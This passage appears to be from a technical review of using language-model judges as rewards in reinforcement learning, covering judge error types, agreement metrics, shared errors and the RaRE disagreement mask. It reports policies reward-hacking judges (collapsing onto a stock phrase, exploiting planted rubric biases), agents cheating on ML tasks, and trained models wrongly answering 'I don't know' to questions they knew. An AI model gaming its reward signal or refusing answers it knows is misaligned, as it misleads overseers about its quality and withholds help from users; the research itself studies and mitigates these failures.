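The starting policy matters as much as the rule. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote word B during training, so the rule about word B had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss rule, which had only held back the other two models. The main results held over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but they all come from one arithmetic task with errors the researchers planted.

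### Training with real judges

Collapses also happen when nobody plants the error. Gupta and Joshi collect several:

- In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted as a correct solution.
- Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy with a pass/fail judge on mathematics from ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto responses with no solution in them, within about 170 steps.
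- Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a reward model designed to grade single steps of reasoning as the judge of whole answers. The accuracy of a small policy on school mathematics dropped from 71% to 31%.

Exploits can take a while to appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two. A short trial run could have missed most of the six exploits.

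Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges correctly predicted more than 90% of the passing tests, but the smaller one wrongly predicted that more of the failing tests would pass. Each result comes from a single run.

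Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of real judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They used 12 judges to train Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial tasks with rubrics, and had three leading models grade the results. The table gives scores on the harder medical tasks for six of the settings. Accuracy is how often the judge agreed with the three graders on a separate set of responses.

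| Judge used in training | Judge's accuracy | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Cheap judges often did well. Across the three fields, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison, and Gemma's grading cost about 1% as much as the three graders'. A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict the outcome of training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had similar accuracy and the same F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, but training with Gemma more than doubled the policy's score while training with Qwen halved it.

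The cause of that failure is unknown. Qwen3 8B did just as badly with policies of other sizes as it did in the run where it graded a copy of itself. In the initial screening, it returned no verdict on 8.2% of criteria, compared with 2.7% or less for the other eleven judges. Missing verdicts could distort the rewards, though the researchers didn't test this. They didn't repeat the runs with controlled seeds, so small differences in the table mean little.

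With LFM2 24B as the judge, the outcome again depended on the policy. The judge's verdicts were close to chance, yet the 8B policy finished above its starting score. The 1.7B policy collapsed, and its responses shrank from about 800 tokens to one.

Using a stronger judge does not fix a flawed rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta and Joshi report that when a stronger judge supplied the rewards, judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts.

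### Does the type of error settle the dispute?

The titles *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* appear to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi's explanation, which is only partly convincing, is that the two papers studied different types of error. The first mainly tested random flips, and the second mainly tested wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes.

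At low noise, there is little disagreement to resolve. With 10% noise, randomly flipping whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 0.6 points late in training, and wrong labels lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's by 1.5. Randomly flipping single responses lowered the best score by 3.6. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the random errors were not clearly milder than the wrong labels. The claim that noise is "destructive" is based largely on runs in which half or all of the labels were wrong, or 62% in the database task, while the claim that noisy rewards are "good enough" is based on runs with at most 30% of groups flipped.

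At higher rates, the percentages are no longer comparable, because flipping half of all groups removes the information about correctness from every problem, while wrong labels on half the problems leave the other half intact.

Whether an error repeats probably matters as much as its type. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which make the same mistake every time on the same answer. A language-model judge makes both random and repeated errors. Errors that change with the wording or the random draw average out, but those that recur every time, such as a misinterpretation of the rubric, do not.

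The type of error predicts collapse better than the error rate does. In the main experiments of Egashira and colleagues, only an exploitable false positive made a policy collapse, and random errors of up to 50% never did. However, Llama-3.1-8B did collapse under random flips. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* doesn't separate the judges' errors by type, so it can't settle the question. It does show that ordinary judges with many errors can train a policy well, but that an occasional judge with similar accuracy fails badly.

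### When a wrong score helps

Some errors may even speed up learning, according to Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They analyzed a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. When the possible responses have no features in common, training changes the logit of each one, the number that determines its probability, at this rate:

rate of change of the logit = probability of the response × its advantage

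Here the advantage is the reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy gives a bad answer worth 0 60% of the time, a mediocre one worth 0.5 39% of the time, and an excellent one worth 1 the remaining 1%. The average reward is 0.205. Weighted by probability, the mediocre answer's advantage is 0.39 × 0.295, or 0.115, while the excellent one's is 0.01 × 0.795, or 0.008. Training therefore favours the mediocre answer at first, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01 and training favours only the excellent answer.

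The benefit may be smaller in practice because the proof assumes exact gradients rather than sampled responses. Fewer than 8% of groups of eight responses would contain the excellent answer, and with every other answer's reward at 0, the remaining groups would produce no update.

In the same analysis, a wrong score on a very unlikely response has little effect. A wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average also usually has little effect, unless the response was one of the best. The arithmetic experiments fit the first result, since rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to fade out. The errors that matter for a gate are mainly scores that are too high on responses the policy already gives often.

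Shang and colleagues used this idea to modify ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, so that it accounts for how much each error would harm training. The modified versions usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### What disagreement can and cannot tell a gate

A gate based on how often judges disagree can flag a run that is merely slow and miss one that is dangerous. Suppose two judges each get 15% of their verdicts wrong, independently and at random. They disagree on 25.5% of responses, but each has a J of 0.7, and training with either would probably just take longer. Now suppose two judges are always right, except that both pass any response containing the phrase that led to the collapse at 12.8%. They never disagree, even when the policy has learned to use the phrase in every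 response. Two judges that use the same wrong answer key can also agree on every response.

If only one of the judges has the blind spot, disagreement starts low and rises as the exploit spreads, so a low rate early in training does not rule out a problem. A rising rate is a warning sign, although it can also mean that the responses have become harder to judge. To tell which is happening, the designer has to look at the responses the judges disagree on, check whether they share a feature that is becoming more common, and compare some of their scores with those from a source that does not share the judges' errors.

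## Measuring how reliable a judge is

To build a gate, designers need a measure of how far to trust a judge. They can get one by comparing the judge with other judges, with itself, or with people. Only the comparison with people can show directly that a judge is wrong. But people can't label thousands of responses at every training step, so gates mostly use the other two comparisons.

### Agreement between judges

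Raw agreement is the share of responses to which two judges give the same verdict. It takes a second judge and no human labels, but it has an obvious flaw. Two judges that pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither pays any attention to the responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance.

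The correction can be large. In both columns of this table, two judges score 100 responses and agree on 84 of them.

| | Most responses pass | Half the responses pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 80 | 42 |
| Both judges fail | 4 | 42 |
| Only the first judge passes | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second judge passes | 8 | 8 |
| Each judge's pass rate | 88% | 50% |
| Chance agreement | 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
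| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

When one judge in the left column fails a response, the other also fails it in only 4 of 12 cases, compared with 42 of 50 in the right column. The judges in the left column agree mostly on passes, which is easy when nearly every response passes.

Real judges show the same effect. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to decide whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. On tasks whose data contained nothing to learn, the judges agreed on 86.4% of the runs, but kappa was only 0.52. One judge found cheating in 12% of these runs and the other in 21%, so they would have agreed on about 72% of them by chance.

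Judges that disagree about some labels may still rank responses similarly. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four judges label 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law. They turned their main judge's labels into preferences between pairs of answers, then did the same with the other judges' labels. The other labels preserved 91.7% of the preferences and reversed only 1.2%. The rest presumably became ties, which give GRPO less information but don't push the policy toward the worse answer as reversals do.

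Kappa can also fall during training just because the policy has improved, even if the judges' error rates stay the same. Both columns of the table could come from the same two judges. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 8.8% of bad responses and wrongly fails 8.8% of good ones, independently of the other. Each then has a J of 0.82, whatever the share of good responses. The expected counts are those in the right column if half the responses are good, and those in the left column if 96% are good. Kappa drops from 0.68 in the first case to 0.24 in the second, so a gate with a fixed kappa threshold might shut off the judge in a successful run. The drop is still somewhat informative, because when 96% of the responses are good, about 70% of each judge's fails are mistakes.

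Graded scores rarely match exactly, so designers usually measure their spread instead. With two judges, this is the gap between their scores for a response, and with more, it is the standard deviation. A raw gap can overstate or understate disagreement. If one judge scores every response in a group 0.2 lower than the other, the gap is large but the two sets of advantages are identical. If one judge gives four responses 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 and the other gives the same scores in reverse order, no gap exceeds 0.04, but GRPO would give the first response an advantage of 1.41 under one judge and −1.41 under the other. Comparing the advantages each judge would produce avoids both problems.

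### Scoring the same response again

A judge may also give the same response a different score on a second call, because language models usually generate text with some randomness.

The simplest check is to run the judge several times on the same response and count how often its verdicts match. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same judge evaluated ten fixed responses ten times each, and its verdicts on the rubric criteria agreed 98.3% of the time, though ten responses are a small sample. Whether the remaining noise matters also depends on how much the responses in a group differ.

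Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, measure both together. They needed judges to train a model for legal, tax and news work at the company Thomson Reuters, and screened candidates as follows:

1. The judge scores every response to a fixed set of prompts several times, with identical settings.
2. The variance of each response's repeated scores, averaged over all responses, is the judge's noise.
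3. One score drawn at random for each response imitates training, where the judge scores each response once. The expected variance of these single scores within a group is the total variance.
4. The total variance is the sum of the noise and the stable differences between responses, so subtracting the noise leaves the signal.

The result is a signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR:

SNR² = (total variance / noise variance) − 1

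Suppose a judge scores three responses twice each and gives 0.7 and 0.9 to the first, 0.5 and 0.7 to the second, and 0.3 and 0.5 to the third. The variance within each pair is 0.02, which is the noise variance. The expected variance across responses, using one score for each, is 0.05. Subtracting the noise leaves a signal variance of 0.03, so SNR² is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 and the SNR is about 1.2. A real estimate would need far more responses.

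A judge that scores at random has an SNR of zero on average. At an SNR of 1, signal and noise are equally large, and a response's advantage correlates at 0.71 with the advantage it would get from the judge's average scores. The earlier example, with a quality spread of 0.05 and a noise spread of 0.10, has an SNR of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues used the ratio to reject weak combinations of model, prompt and settings before asking experts to check the rest. They call the ratio an imperfect diagnostic, but found that it predicted whether a reward would rise during reinforcement learning. However, the arithmetic experiments showed that a rising reward does not prove that the policy is getting better.

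The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) counts anything the judge repeats as signal, so a judge that scored only by length could have an excellent SNR. Chen and colleagues therefore treat agreement with experts as a separate property, which the SNR cannot establish.

Re-scoring can also miss noise. A judge that always gives the same text the same score might still change its score when the wording changes, as happened with the travel plans in Zheng and colleagues' study. Researchers can also vary the judge's instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, gave judges strict, neutral and permissive versions of the same decision rule and counted how often all three led to the same verdict.

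### Contradictory preferences

Some judges compare two responses at a time instead of scoring each one. Such a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three preferences, so at least one of them must be wrong if the responses have a true order. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, proposed measuring how often this happens and called the measure the Conflict Detection Rate. In the current version of the paper, *Voting with the Graph*, it is the Cycle Incidence Rate:

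cycle incidence rate = prompts with at least one cycle / all prompts

For each prompt, the judge compares every pair of responses. The software draws an arrow from each winner to the loser, with no arrow for a tie, then looks for a cycle, which is a path that leads back to its start. With four responses per prompt, the share of prompts with a cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that picked every winner at random would produce a cycle for 62.5% of prompts with four responses and 25% with three, so rates are comparable only when the number of responses is the same.

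The measure needs no labels or second judge, but it misses many errors. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge gets one of the six comparisons wrong. If it reverses two neighbours, such as B and C, the ranking is still consistent (A, C, B, D). Only the other three possible mistakes create a cycle. Neighbours are closest in quality, so the undetected mistakes are also likely to be the most common.

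Cycles don't reveal a consistent bias either, since a judge that always preferred the longer response would never produce one. *Voting with the Graph* therefore treats cycles as a sign of random error, and its comparison of judges shows that a judge with a lower cycle rate is not always more accurate. But cycles may not be random if a judge weighs several qualities, because it could consistently prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for tone.

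Comparing every pair also takes many more judge calls as the group grows, from 28 for eight responses to 120 for 16. The measure does not apply to a judge that gives each response a number, because numbers always form a ranking, however noisy they are.

### Error rates against human labels

Human labels make it possible to measure a judge's false positives and false negatives separately and to calculate J from them. They also give the pass-rate drift, which is the judge's pass rate minus the pass rate in the human labels. The drift is positive when the judge is too lenient and negative when it is too strict.

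A single accuracy figure can hide these differences. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* tested eight judges on 624 claims, each with a cited source. In one of the two tasks, the judges decided whether the source supported the claim, and only 18.4% of the claims were supported. The table compares two of the judges on that task. The false-positive rates, J and the drift are calculated from the published figures.

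| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Kappa with the human-reviewed labels | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| False-negative rate | 18% | 47% |
| False-positive rate | 14% | 2% |
| J | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Pass-rate drift | +8 points | −7 points |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B score about the same on F1 and kappa. If 18.4% of responses were good, the two judges would also give nearly the same average advantage gap between good and bad responses in large groups (1.54 and 1.58). But GPT-5.4-mini accepts about six times as many unsupported claims as GPT-OSS-120B, and a policy can learn to produce the responses that a judge wrongly accepts. GPT-OSS-120B rejects almost half of the supported claims, so a policy trained with it might learn to cite less or to hedge.

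A judge's error rate on a whole test set can understate its error rate on the responses that a gate acts on. To make labels for two tasks, judging whether a source is relevant and whether it supports a claim, six language models gave verdicts on 1,248 decisions. A human reviewed them all and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. On those 378, individual models matched the human 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on support. So when judges disagree, falling back on one of them may be little better than chance.

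Human labels also go out of date, because they describe the responses in the test set while training keeps changing what the policy writes. The judge that overrates responses containing one phrase would still have a J of 0.99 on the original labels, even after the policy learned to use that phrase. Tracking the judge's reliability during training requires new human labels on at least a small sample of recent responses.

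### When judges share their mistakes

Agreement between judges would be strong evidence if they made their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine leading models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and took the majority label as correct.

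The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula used earlier for correlated errors within a GRPO group also gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

For this panel, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. More judges with the same correlation would add little, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6 votes.

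The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Judges make some of the same errors because some items are difficult, but how much people disagreed about each item explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown.

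Other panels show the same loss. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check product labels for online shops, reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the model helped more than changing the prompt.

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models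 was only 0.07.

A designer might conclude that a strong judge should have a weak partner. The table shows estimates for a main judge that is right 92% of the time, using error correlations from Hossain and colleagues. The last row is hypothetical.

| Second judge | How often the two disagree | Main judge's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 6% | 40% |
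| An open-weight model, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 35% | 55% |
| An independent judge, 92% accurate | 15% | 92% |

The weaker partner exposes more of the main judge's errors, but it disagrees with the main judge on more than a third of cases, and the main judge is right in about seven out of eight of those. A mask based on this pair would throw away far more good scores than bad ones. The number of effective votes doesn't reflect this problem, because it measures how independent the errors are, not how many there are. In the experiment, a mixed panel of 11 judges had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

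Agreement between judges is least informative on hard cases. Over all 1,258 runs in the cheating study, the two judges agreed 93.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. Prasad and colleagues also had people label a small set of deliberately difficult runs. Where the judges agreed, they matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases, or 78%. Each judge alone matched it in 19 of 25, or 76%, so agreement added almost no information about whether a verdict was right. The sample is too small for a precise rate (the 95% interval for the 78% figure runs from about 58% to 90%), and it is weak evidence about ordinary runs.

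Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, prove a general limit. Their method scores each response in two ways and uses the difference to detect undeserved rewards. The first part of their Theorem 3.1 shows that a single score cannot reveal such a reward, because an honest high score and an inflated one look the same. The second part concerns an error that raises every score of a response by the same amount:

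(first score + error) − (second score + error) = first score − second score

When two judges share the same error, it cancels out of the differences between their scores, which are the same as they would be without it. Any test based on these differences therefore flags inflated and uninflated scores at the same rate, so its J is zero. If it wrongly flags 5% of uninflated scores, it misses 95% of inflated ones. Adding more judges with the same error would not help.

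The theorem covers only errors that are exactly equal. If one judge overrates a response by 0.4 and the other by 0.3, their scores differ by only 0.1, which ordinary noise could easily hide.

### What policies inherit from judges

Shared mistakes are worse if the policy applies them to prompts it never saw in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied when that happens, using 814 training runs. The runs trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

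When a grader made mistakes about individual answers, the policy learned to exploit them mostly on the training questions. In one test, an artificial grader accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary rule that covered 35% of them. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, about what chance would produce. The policy had memorized which wrong answers to the training questions the grader accepted.

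A judge's rejection of answers in one category did affect how the model answered other questions in that category. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that Llama already answered correctly. A Qwen judge on a strict setting rejected 11 of these answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of 187 other questions about former-state capitals that it had answered correctly before. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

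To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient setting and changed only the 12 verdicts. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. When they blocked the words "I don't know" in the policies trained with strict judges, Llama gave the right capital for about 95% of those it had refused, so training had not erased the answers.

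The policy's refusals also went beyond the judges' rejections. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. On the strict setting, the judges accepted 13% to 45% of the correct answers about former states and 54% to 92% of those about present-day states. Llama widened this gap, refusing 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and only 1% to 6% of the present-day ones.

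Using several judges did not prevent the problem. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges with the same strictness rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two policies then refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. A gate based on agreement between judges would have kept most of these scores.

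Overall figures would not have shown the loss either. Policies trained by strict judges refused to give an answer they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and were equally likely to say "I don't know." The two groups differed in which questions they refused. To detect this, Yue and Vance recommend running the judge on probably correct answers before training and counting its rejections separately for each kind of question.

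The judges' knowledge, by contrast, hardly carried over to new questions. Even training with graders that had the right answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with a judge-free reward based on the policy's own most common answer. The policies trained with the judge-free reward refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about the capitals of former states.

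These results come from short factual questions, and the researchers have not shown that they hold for longer responses. They tried one other task, refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so that attempt did not settle the question. The form of an answer did carry over to new questions, where graders that rewarded long answers produced longer answers in all eight runs. *Judging the Judges*, by Liu and colleagues, reports a similar effect, with training on several of the judges greatly increasing the length of responses.

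### Accurate judges and useful judges

A judge with better verdicts does not always train a better policy. The contrast between Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B was an extreme example. Zhang and colleagues found a milder one when they changed only the form of the verdict.

One study had judges score each rubric criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. It trained two small policies with two judges on medical and scientific questions and tested each on two sets of questions per field, which gave 16 comparisons. Policies trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of them. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, they scored higher in seven of eight, although using ratings made that judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings.

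Ties probably explain much of this. If six of eight responses earn 0.8 and the other two earn 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the reward gives no way to rank the two responses in a tied pair. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings, and in seven they also reduced the share of groups in which every response had the same reward. Ratings also agreed more across repeated calls in seven of the eight settings.

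The gains were small. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, ratings raised the HealthBench score from 0.261 to 0.269 and the score on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, from 0.557 to 0.589. Some other differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. "Accuracy" meant agreement with the majority of three stronger language models, so errors that those models shared would have counted as correct.

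In another of their tests, the judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training did go together. Asking the judge for its verdict first and its explanation afterwards gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. This may be because a weak judge that starts with a poor explanation then gives a verdict that matches it.

Judges agree more easily on a coarse scale, since scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as a pass. Someone designing a gate who chose judges and scales only by their agreement would therefore tend to favour rewards that give more responses the same score. Measuring the tie rate on the same sample would reveal this before training starts.

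## Dropping individual responses on which judges disagree

When two judges rate a response very differently, a gate can drop that response so that the policy learns only from the rest of the group. Liu and colleagues apply this idea in *Judging the Judges* with RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), which combines a mask that removes disputed responses with a reward that gives more weight to the more confident judge.

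### How the mask works

Two judges rate each response against the same rubric. RaRE expresses the gap between their ratings as a fraction of the largest gap the scale allows:

gap = (higher rating − lower rating) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

If the gap exceeds the threshold, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the responses it keeps, so the dropped response's advantage is zero.

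For medical prompts, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.30, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The table applies that threshold to a group of eight responses, using the mean of the two ratings as the reward. The gate masks the last two.

| Response | First judge | Second judge | Gap | Mean rating | Advantage without the mask | Advantage with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.63 | 1.79 |
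| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | −1.63 | −1.79 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.0 | −0.82 | 0 |

The mask also makes the kept responses' advantages larger. The squared distances from the average sum to 2.5. The substituted rewards add nothing to this sum, but GRPO still divides it by eight, so the standard deviation is √(2.5/8), or 0.56. In a group of only the six kept responses, it would be √(2.5/6), or 0.65. The kept advantages are therefore √(8/6), or about 1.15, times as large as they would be in that smaller group.

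The enlargement grows with the number of masked responses. If the judges agree on only two responses out of eight and those two have different rewards, their advantages are +2 and −2, however small the difference. A group that the judges mostly disagree about can therefore give individual responses larger advantages than an undisputed group does. If the kept responses all have the same reward, the group has no effect. If the mask removes all eight, there is no average to substitute and the software has to skip the group.

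It is unclear whether this enlargement occurred in the RaRE experiments. The paper's appendix lists both "per-group standardization" and "scale_rewards: false" among the training settings. The second setting turns off division by the standard deviation, according to the training library's documentation (Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*), and without that division the mask would leave the kept advantages in the table unchanged. But Liu and colleagues may have standardized the rewards before passing them to the library, in which case both entries would be correct and the enlargement would apply.

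Giving the masked responses zero advantage removed their effect completely in these runs because there was no penalty for moving the policy away from a reference model. With such a penalty, a masked response would still pull the policy toward the reference model.

### Weighting judges by confidence

The second part of RaRE uses more than the rating a judge writes down. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a judge that answers "4" may have been almost certain or may have nearly answered "2". RaRE reads the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens at the position of the rating, discards any that are not ratings and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For each judge it then computes:

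expected rating = sum of (rating × its probability)

variance = sum of ((rating − expected rating)² × its probability)

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

The reward is the average of the expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5. Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance 0.09 and its confidence 0.92. The other judge is evenly split between 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, its variance 1 and its confidence 0.5. The weighted average is 3.71, compared with 3.55 if both judges counted equally. The mask also uses the expected ratings. Here they differ by 1.1, which gives a gap of 0.275 when divided by 4, so RaRE keeps the response.

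Adding 1 to the variance keeps the weights fairly even. The largest possible variance on this scale is 4, for a judge split equally between 1 and 5, and that judge still gets a weight of 0.2. The method also needs token probabilities, which Google's interface for Gemini doesn't return, so Liu and colleagues used whole-number ratings whenever Gemini was one of the judges.

### Results

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps, with eight prompts and 64 responses per step. They tested the medical policies on the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Because it was also one of the training judges, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, grade the same answers.

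| Source of the training reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average with mask | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | – |
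| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence with mask | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The full RaRE method scored highest with both graders. It beat the policy trained by the best single judge by 2.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded and by 2.3 when GLM did. Switching the grader from GPT-4o-mini to GLM lowered the score of the policy trained by GPT-4o-mini alone by 3.1 points, but lowered RaRE's by only 0.9, so RaRE's lead probably isn't due to using GPT-4o-mini as both judge and grader. That overlap may explain the smaller lead of the plain average with the mask, which beat the policy trained by DeepSeek alone when GPT-4o-mini graded but lost to it when GLM did.

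The mask raised scores much more for policies trained on averaged rewards than for one trained on a single judge's reward. It added 4.0 points with the plain average and 3.4 with the confidence-weighted one. In another run, GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, and DeepSeek's ratings only determined which responses to mask. That policy scored 0.342, just 0.3 points more than without the mask. Without a mask, both averages did worse than the better of their two judges alone, so much of the mask's gain may have come from undoing the damage done by averaging.

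With the mask in place, training on whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave a score of 0.295, 6.9 points below the full method. Liu and colleagues credit the confidence weighting for the difference, but the weighting also replaces whole numbers with fractional ratings, which produce fewer ties. Another of their tests makes the weighting hard to interpret. Using the probability of the most likely rating as the confidence, instead of 1 / (1 + variance), lowered the score on a subset of 1,000 prompts from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained policy. Yet the two formulas give almost identical rewards in the example above (both about 3.71).

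Differences between training runs could account for some of these gaps. RaRE's published 95% interval, 0.353 to 0.374, lies above those of all the single judges, but it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. The threshold tests give a rough idea of how much repeated runs might vary. Because ratings are whole numbers, no possible level of disagreement lies between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30, so both apply the same rule. Yet the two runs scored 0.301 and 0.330 on the subset, a larger difference than RaRE's lead over the best single judge.

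On GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, Liu and colleagues averaged five training runs for each method. The full RaRE method scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a gap of less than one question on the 99-question test half and not statistically significant. They also tested one policy of each kind on all 198 questions, with the answer choices in ten different orders. RaRE averaged 39.3%, the best single judges 38.4% and the untrained policy 37.0%. RaRE's lead over the single judges was again not significant.

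The gain may also depend on how the policy is trained. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the plain average with the mask scored 0.295 on the HealthBench subset, the same as with GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek alone. All the RaRE results come from one policy with 4 billion parameters. The runs lasted only 100 steps, which might be too short to show whether the mask prevents exploits that take longer to appear.

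A second judge need not be expensive. The judges for one full RaRE run cost $4.46, while using GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and produced a lower score (0.335). Querying two judges in turn raised the median scoring time per batch from 1.01 to 2.06 seconds, but parallel calls would avoid most of that delay.

### What the judges disagreed about

To find out why judges disagree, Liu and colleagues examined responses that the mask had removed in four further runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. The mask removed 25.35% of the 25,600 responses in these runs, or about two in every group of eight. GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.61% of the removed responses higher than the DeepSeek model had.

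Such one-sided disagreement is not random. In one example, the rubric required the response to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the response said overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. In the other example, the response chose the right hormone but left out a mechanism that the rubric listed as essential. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.00 and DeepSeek rated it 2.63.

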